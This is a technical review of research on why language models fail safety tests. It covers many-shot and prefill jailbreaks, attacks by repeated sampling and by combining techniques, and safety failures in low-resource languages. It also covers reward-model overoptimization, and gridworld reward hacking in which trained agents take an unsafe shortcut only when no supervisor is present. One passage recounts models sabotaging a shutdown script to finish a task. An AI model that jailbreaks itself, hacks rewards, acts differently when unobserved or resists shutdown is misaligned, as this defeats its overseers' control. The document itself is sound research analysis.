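Doubling the intercept makes the model look far safer with a single example, but an attacker can cancel the gain by using four times as many examples. With the reduced slope, the attack rarely works even with a thousand examples. An ordinary safety test, with no examples in the prompt, would give the doubled intercept a better score, even though the reduced slope protects better against attacks that use many examples.

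Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and left the slope almost unchanged. They then trained the model to give harmless answers to the attack itself, using prompts that contained up to ten examples. This also raised only the intercept. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes. Harmless tasks also followed power laws, which suggested that a defense might damage in-context learning in general.

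The paper also contains evidence against reading these results as a sign of a deep limit in the model. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on one category of requests. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced that rate to 2%, so the model could still produce the safe behavior after a long run of bad examples. The researchers did not test what the warning did to harmless requests, and they left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might work.

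In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 65 invented exchanges, and each attack ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that require in-context learning. Half of the attacks used made-up labels for the user and the assistant. An attacker would need such labels if the company hosting the model removed the standard ones from users' messages.

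Each cell in the middle columns below gives the intercept and then the slope, for attacks of up to 48 examples. The slope is the change each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means more examples make the harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Original model, standard labels removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, standard labels removed | Inappropriate answers to the longest attack, before and after fine-tuning |
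|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 0.05, −0.022 | 0.10, −0.011 | 0.10, −0.013 | 44%, 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 0.18, −0.003 | 0.16, +0.010 | 0.21, +0.003 | 29%, 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 0.19, −0.007 | 0.16, +0.002 | 0.18, +0.001 | 21%, 4% |
| Insults | 0.37, −0.013 | 0.35, +0.001 | 0.37, +0.005 | 96%, 0% |

The last column covers attacks with the standard labels, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first and third columns of numbers compare the two models under the same conditions. On three of the four sets, fine-tuning barely changed the intercept but completely removed the decline. Sets 2 and 3 came from sources outside the training data, so the improvement extended beyond familiar requests.

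Set 1 still had a negative slope, even though the training data included requests from the same source. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks on it would start to work again at about 256 examples, which would need roughly four times the 8,192 tokens they allowed. After fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests and did equally well on a task it could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. In long harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's answers.

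### Whether the two results conflict

The two experiments differ in the model, the training data and the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples per prompt and, in the supervised version, tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths that their training had covered. Both results would follow if models resist attacks of the lengths they were trained on and fail on longer ones. The unchanged slope in the first study would then result from a gap in training coverage, which the second study would have filled only up to 48 examples.

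Ackerman and Panickssery offer another explanation, that the result depended on the made-up labels. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. They also suspect that their small model sometimes resisted made-up labels only because it could not interpret them, so a larger model might be harder to protect.

One could separate these explanations by training the same Llama model on attacks of at most ten examples, with the made-up labels included, and testing it on attacks of 48. A second experiment could train a larger model on attacks of 65 examples and test it on attacks of several hundred. So far, there is good evidence that the slope was not a fixed property of the Llama model at these lengths, but only weak evidence that the same is true for much longer attacks on larger models.

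The theorem by Wolf and colleagues assumes that bad text makes further bad text more likely, and this fine-tuning seems to have weakened that effect within the tested range.

### A Bayesian account of the slope

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, replaced the power law with a formula whose terms have a clearer meaning. As in the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, the examples in the prompt are evidence for one behavior over another. With two behaviors, the probability of the next example after $n$ others is

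$$\frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behavior, before any examples, and $P_+$ is the probability of each example under this behavior. The same quantities for the other behavior are $\rho_-$ and $P_-$. $K$ measures how much the model learns from one example and is unrelated to the $K$ in the power law.

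Lowering the prior of a harmful behavior, like lowering the weight of the bad component in the mixture model, only adds a fixed number of examples to the attack, while lowering $K$ multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs. A lower prior thus resembles a higher intercept, and a lower $K$ resembles a flatter slope.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small models trained on artificial text from five sources, each with its own statistical pattern. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. The two formulas fitted complete curves about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only one of the five sources. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Larger models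 needed more fine-tuning before they stopped recovering the other sources' patterns.

They also compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after Meta's instruction and safety training. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but not the slope, which is how easily the model picked up the behavior from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the safety-trained version of this model and flattened the slope with more targeted data. The slope that remained after Meta's training was therefore mostly due to undertraining, at least for attacks of moderate length.

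The fine-tuned model does not fit this simple account perfectly. On some test sets, more bad examples made the harmful answer slightly less likely, which would not happen if each example counted as evidence for the harmful behavior. The model had apparently learned to refuse after a run of bad examples.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same prompt many times and wait for a bad answer. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how the share of requests that an attacker fails to jailbreak shrinks with the number of attempts $k$. Their formula is

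$$1-\Pi_k\approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

where $\Pi_k$ is the probability of at least one unsafe answer, and $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. For ordinary requests, $\mu$ was about zero and the share fell slowly, as a power of $k$. Adding an adversarial string to the request could make $\mu$ positive, and the share then fell exponentially.

The difference depends on the requests that the model handles most safely. If each answer to a request is safe with probability $p$, then $k$ answers are all safe with probability $p^k$. Suppose $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. After 99 attempts, 1% of requests have produced no unsafe answer, because $p$ is very close to 1 for some requests. If the attack lowers the highest value of $p$ to 0.9, so that $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 0.9, that share falls to about three in ten million.

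Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, kept the slow pattern under attack. The models differ in many ways and the researchers did not vary the training, so we cannot tell from the curves what caused the difference.

The exponential pattern may also come partly from the test. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the pattern is consistent with the limited number of prompts in the test set, and that the power law's exponent drifts as attempts increase. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and if the model has any chance of failing on it, the curve must eventually become exponential. A developer who compares these curves before and after adding safety data should therefore use the same, sufficiently large set of prompts for both.

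### Combinations of known attacks

Safety data might cover each of several attacks but not their combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by combining three well-known jailbreak techniques that, according to the paper, work poorly on their own. One technique alone succeeded in 14.3% of cases, and all three together succeeded in 71.4%. One pair did as well as all three.

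The paper concludes that safety training has taught the model to resist individual techniques but does not generalize to combinations of them. The evidence is thin. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the reported rates equal 1/7 and 5/7, so the comparison may rest on only seven outcomes, one per category. The paper gives a separate result for just one of the three techniques, so it doesn't establish that the model resisted the other two on their own.

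Shida and colleagues also argue that there are too many combinations for training data to cover. That would matter less if training on some combinations protected against others. Howe and colleagues found such transfer between some attacks but not others, and Canale's models mostly kept a backdoor when the training data lacked its trigger. A developer could train gpt-oss-20b on some pairs of techniques and test it on new pairs, and also test it on harmless requests in the same format to measure over-refusal. If attack success fell on the new pairs without more over-refusal, the original failure was undertraining. If it fell only on the pairs used in training, the developer could repeat the test with more varied training pairs, or with a larger model trained on the original pairs.

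## Tests on a finished model: internal representations and repeated sampling

Experiments with safety data need a new training run for every condition. Two other tests take less compute because they use the model as it is. A developer with the weights can check whether the network already holds the information it would need to behave safely. Anyone who can query the model can give it the same request many times and see whether it fails the same way each time.

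### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Language models often answer harmful requests in Swahili or Khmer that they would refuse in English. The model may not represent such a request as harmful, or it may represent the harm but still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internal representations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights to distinguish these cases. It uses machine translations of the same requests in 23 languages, grouped by how much web text each language has. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle seven, and 43.9% in the six with the least. In those six, they refused only about 10% of harmless requests.

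As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer on the last token of prompt $x$. Aziz and colleagues averaged $h(x)$ over harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot v$$

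The score $s(x)$ measures how far a prompt lies along the harmful direction $v$. The researchers scored prompts in the other languages, which they had not used to compute $v$. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time.

A score can predict harmfulness without influencing what the model does, so they also changed the activations. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $v$, which sets every prompt's score to zero. In the well-resourced languages, this cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and to below 15% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Adding a fixed amount of the direction, as in Guan and colleagues' steering, restored many of the missing refusals in low-resource languages, but these languages needed a larger amount than the others.

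The larger push was necessary because harmful prompts in these languages score lower. Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 6, and harmful English prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If harmful Khmer prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, a cutoff of 3 would separate them well, but the model's cutoff of 6 lets nearly all the harmful ones through.

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to correct the models without changing their weights. They trained a small classifier on the activations, using prompts in the well-resourced languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The system adds the direction if the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes the direction otherwise. The table shows averages over the six low-resource languages.

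| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Share of remaining failures where the system added the direction in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 28.8%, 62.7% | 13.5%, 20.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 70.3%, 90.8% | 10.1%, 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.5%, 48.0% | 5.9%, 6.5% | 50.3% |
| Average | 43.9%, 67.2% | 9.8%, 12.7% | |

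These results are evidence against missing capacity as the cause of many of the failures. If a network were too small to detect harm in Khmer, a direction computed from English, French and Japanese prompts should not separate harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones. Changing the activations at one layer should not make the network refuse in Khmer if it had no means of doing so. The classifier only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a cutoff, which the model's own later layers could probably learn to do. Fine-tuning on refusals in these languages is therefore worth trying, although Aziz and colleagues did not test it. The results are also compatible with a wrong objective, since a model rewarded in training for answering such requests could detect the harm and answer anyway.

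About a third of the harmful requests still got an answer. In Gemma 2, the classifier had labeled nearly all of these requests harmless, so a better cutoff might fix them. In Qwen2.5, the system had usually added the direction, but the model still did not refuse. For example, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, but Qwen2.5 refused only 32.2%. Such cases could mean that the model lacks the capacity, or the researchers may have added the direction in the wrong place or by the wrong amount. Llama 3.1 became less safe when the classifier had no examples in the target language.

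The choice of prompts also weakens the evidence that the models represent harmfulness. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, so the direction may partly separate topics or styles. A harder test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as Gupta and colleagues did.

### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets researchers follow a failure as it develops. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict at every token of the reasoning whether the model would refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped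 sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. Safer reasoning models showed little or no drop.

The researchers traced this "refusal cliff" to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Silencing the 3% of heads that most lowered the refusal score brought the attack success rate below 10%. Yin and colleagues warn that silencing heads can damage other abilities, because the same heads serve several purposes.

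They therefore also used the cliff to choose training data. They measured how far the score fell between the reasoning and the answer for each of 40,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest drops. The two models below are versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Safety examples | Attack success on JailbreakBench (8 billion and 7 billion weights) | Attack success on WildJailbreak (8 billion and 7 billion weights) |
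|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| 700 selected | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |

The 700 examples removed most of the failures, though the full collection did somewhat better. Fine-tuning fixed nearly all the failures without a change of architecture, so the original cause was undertraining, at least on these tests. The models may have needed only a small change, since so few examples were enough. The main comparison does not include 700 examples chosen at random, so it's unclear how much the selection helped. It also doesn't measure over-refusal.

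### Decodable information that a model may not be able to use

The main objection to such tests is that a network may not be able to use information that a researcher can decode from it. A probe has its own weights and learns from its own labels, so it can pick up something that the network computed for another purpose, such as choosing vocabulary, and does not use when deciding whether to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. A high score in the middle of the reasoning may therefore mean only that the text is about something dangerous, not that the model was about to refuse.

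Changing the activations answers part of this objection. If removing a direction stops refusals, later layers must depend on it in some way. Aziz and colleagues also calibrated classifiers on random directions with the same examples. These did worse than the classifiers built from the harmful directions, so the latter's performance did not come only from tuning the cutoff. But in their correction, an outside classifier decides when to add the direction. The experiment therefore shows that the information is there and that the model can often refuse, but not that the model could learn to connect the two by itself. Steering can also fail when the information is easy to decode, as it did on the Amharic requests that Qwen2.5 kept answering.

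A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence of missing capacity. Most probes test for a single direction or a weighted sum, so they can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

The most direct way to test whether a model can use the information is to fine-tune it on a few examples and see whether it starts to do so. The reasoning models did after fine-tuning on the 700 examples, which is stronger evidence than the probe's scores.

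### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

A developer can also test for an unused ability without a probe, by writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tried this on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when they began its answer with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training would only have to make such an opening likely for the model to look safe.

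Existing safety training seems to do mainly that. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed most on the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer $h$, made up of tokens $h_1, h_2, \dots$, is a product:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\;P(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)$$

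If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor is still close to 1. An attacker who can supply the opening bypasses the first factor. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases. The prefix injection of Wei and colleagues exploits the same weakness by having the model write the opening itself.

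Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training data leave out. People who write sample refusals don't begin them with harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. This gap in coverage can arise even if the reward is correct.

To fill the gap, they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, the sample answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

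| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial string found with GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Search over sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's vulnerability to supplied openings therefore came mostly from undertraining. Its results on general benchmarks changed little. GCG still worked half as often as before, so the remaining failures may have another cause. Qi and colleagues also expect that attacks adapted to the new training could do better.

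The same weakness helps explain why later training removes safety so easily. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most on the first few tokens. When the researchers changed the loss to keep predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, a full run of this attack raised the rate to only 4.6%. The new training examples, by contrast, did not protect the model against fine-tuning on harmful data.

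### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, it can answer the same request safely once and unsafely the next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to split a model's errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

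Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variance.

In the simplest case, an unsafe answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. If a model answers a request unsafely with probability $p$, its average squared error on that request is $p$, which is the sum of the squared bias, $p^2$, and the variance, $p(1-p)$. Two invented models, D and E, each give unsafe answers 20% of the time on a set of 100 requests. D always fails on the same 20 requests and never on the other 80, while E fails on each request 20% of the time.

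| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |
| Unsafe rate if the system takes a majority vote of five answers | 20% | 6% |
| Requests with at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts | 20% | 89% |

Testing each request once would give D and E about the same score. Taking a majority vote across repeated samples fixes most of E's failures but none of D's. However, E is also much easier to attack, because an attacker only has to repeat a request until E fails.

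Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, repairs to real software checked by automated tests, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Their main results for the multiple-choice questions use a version of the split based on the usual training loss, and other versions gave similar results.

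On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. A blog post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, objects that this could still be a property of the questions, because a long argument can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one, whoever is reasoning. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

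Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar increase on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

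Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers become more consistent. If a larger model lowers squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, its answers vary less, but the share of variance in the error rises from 50% to 80%. RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), complained that the name "incoherence" hides this and that the Hot Mess paper's abstract emphasized the results selectively. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the relationship with size is complex but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" and state that their measure concerns only the composition of errors.

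### What consistency can say about the cause

In statistics, variance usually means how much a model's predictions would change if someone retrained it on a different sample of data. High variance is then a sign of too little data, and it contributes to the estimation error in the standard split. Hägele and colleagues instead drew repeated answers from one fixed model, sometimes with different example questions in the prompt. The weights never changed, so error-incoherence does not measure a shortage of data. Model A in the first invented example, whose safety data contained almost no requests in rare languages, might answer the same 200 attacks unsafely every time. All of its error would then be bias, even though more data would fix it.

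Consistent error does not imply a wrong objective either. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the one its designers intended. Only the second part is a failure of the objective, but repeated sampling measures the two together. They believe that the objectives in their tasks were close to the intended ones, so the bias they measured should mostly be the first part. RobertM similarly points out that the small networks that imitated an optimizer made consistent errors because they lacked ability, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different goal. Even when a model seems to pursue something consistently, its behavior usually fits several objectives.

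Inconsistent answers have several possible causes too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, running each request under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Requests involving copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same category, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen suggests that the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If so, the variation comes partly from an unclear objective, and a developer who took only consistent errors as a sign of a wrong objective would miss this cause. Some of the variation also comes from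 the measurement, because the language model that judged the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that even a coherent model can also give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They recount an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the sabotage largely disappeared, so the original failure was closer to a task limit than to self-preservation.

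To exclude ambiguity and indifference as causes of inconsistency, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another language model group the answers into positions, such that no one could sincerely hold two of them at once. Answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency and an even split between two positions counts as 2. Graham and colleagues suggest that the two excluded causes account for part of the inconsistency in earlier studies. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence on Hägele and colleagues' data. They designed their test to detect only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim that it proves these models coherent.

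On the same test, models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples to study misalignment gave many contradictory answers. GPT-4.1 described itself the same way all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of what it was. A high rate of unsafe answers from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it has acquired a stable bad goal. In two other fine-tuned models, which gave politically slanted answers to questions about economics, adding ordinary examples to the training data restored consistency to its original level. The models were evidently capable of consistency, which the narrow training data had disrupted, although Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials.

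## Experiments with a misspecified reward

Researchers can also deliberately cause a failure by giving a model the wrong objective. They train it on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the intended goal, and measure performance on the intended goal separately. If the objective is at fault, more optimization raises the proxy reward while performance on the intended goal stalls or falls.

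Experiments with a misspecified reward have to measure both the proxy reward and the true reward on new inputs, to rule out overfitting. If the objective is wrong, the proxy reward rises on new inputs too, because the model has learned what the proxy rewards.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one the gold model scored higher as the preferred answer. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on most of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps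 the one the proxy scores highest.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly that gain turns into a loss. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline set in later.

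In this invented example, $\alpha=1$ and a larger proxy model lowers $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.15. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | Distance, $d$ | Gold score with the smaller proxy model | Gold score with the larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

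With the smaller proxy model, a third of the gain has disappeared by 60,000 answers. The chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising, because picking the highest-scoring of more answers can only raise it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it at 60,000, where its prediction held up.

Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion weights raised its starting gold score, but the score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and gold was about as large. The comparison covered only two sizes, but this is what one would expect if the fault lies in the reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

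Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to systematic errors on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length even where it no longer improves the answer. Random errors would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy.

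*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments served as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### When the reward model is undertrained

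A reward model with too little data produces the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy with 12 million weights on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The proxy lacked data rather than training steps, since going through the same comparisons four times changed nothing, while training once on four times as many helped substantially.

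For the language model, this is a failure of the objective. It happens because the reward model is undertrained or too small, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data.

A developer could look for the cause of the reward model's errors by keeping the language model fixed and changing only the reward model. Training the reward model on more comparisons would test for a shortage of data, and making it larger would test for a lack of capacity. Adding comparisons between answers from the partly optimized language model would test for a gap in coverage, because the original data contain few answers like these. If a developer divides the optimization into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each,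 the formula predicts a final gold score $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. With $\beta=0.2$, $d=10$ and four rounds, the gain is 2.8. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

None of these remedies helps if the labels are wrong, a problem that the gold model excludes by design. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge biased toward long answers. Without unbiased labels to compare against, more judgments only make the biased estimate more precise. Having experts check a small sample would reveal more than collecting another 100,000 ordinary labels.

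### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In a small artificial world, researchers can write down the intended goal exactly. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built tasks in which an agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. The reward and the score are the same in "robustness" problems but differ in "specification" problems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these tasks into text. Their prompt shows the grid as characters and lists the four possible moves, but does not mention goals, rewards or safety.

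In the Absent Supervisor task, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1. The short route crosses a punishment tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes. The observed reward deducts 30 points for crossing the tile only in those episodes, but the hidden score always deducts them. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off a single tile.

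Without training on these tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 observed points and 13.4 hidden points in Absent Supervisor. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the model had no access to the reward and may have just taken the shortest path to an obvious goal. To check whether Boat Race was ambiguous, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length scored 48.4 without that instruction, so missing information was only part of the problem. A high hidden score can also be accidental. The same reasoning model did well on a task about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

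They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on the observed reward. GRPO scores each attempt relative to others from the same starting point. The table gives approximate results for the two largest models.

| Model and task | Before training: observed, hidden | After training: observed, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, Absent Supervisor | −50, −56 | 25, 10 (two of three runs) |
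| 14 billion, Absent Supervisor | −63, −63 | 40, 25 |
| 7 billion, Boat Race | −24, −23 | 22, 0 |
| 14 billion, Boat Race | −35, −29 | 22, 0 |

Training widened the gap between the observed and hidden scores in every case, but the hidden score also rose, because the untrained models hardly ever achieved anything. The intended outcome therefore stalled well below its maximum instead of falling as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves. The 14-billion-parameter runs also stopped before fully converging.

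### Failed exploration or a wrong reward

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to failed exploration. A language model can read the grid well enough to find a rewarding strategy almost at once, and training reinforces that strategy before the model has tried a safer one. They tried to fix this by giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, and showing the model more of its past moves. They also added a bonus for varied output, which had no effect at one size and made the output incoherent at ten times that size. None of these changes helped, but they all left the reward unchanged.

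The scores in Absent Supervisor suggest that exploration is only part of the cause. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, the shortcut earns 47 observed points without a supervisor but only 17 hidden ones. Çağatan and Zhao put the best safe score at roughly 40. From these figures one can work out what each strategy would earn on average:

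| Strategy | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way around | 40 | 40 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 43.5 | 28.5 |

The 7-billion-weight model's scores of 25 observed and 10 hidden are consistent with always taking the shortcut. Such a model would earn more observed reward by always going around, so better exploration should help it. However, the strategy that earns the most observed reward is to take the shortcut only when unsupervised. A model that always takes the shortcut cannot average 40 in observed reward, so the 14-billion-weight model, which did, had apparently learned to go around when the supervisor was present. Its hidden score was 15 points higher than the smaller model's but still 15 points below its own observed score, because the observed reward omits the 30-point penalty in the unsupervised half of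 the episodes. Better exploration or a larger model cannot close that gap, because the observed reward favors the unsafe route in those episodes.

In Boat Race, by contrast, the observed reward is almost the same for good and bad behavior. The Qwen3 model that completed laps earned about 24 observed points, and the trained models that stepped back and forth earned about 22. Even if a model tried both, training would only weakly favor laps.

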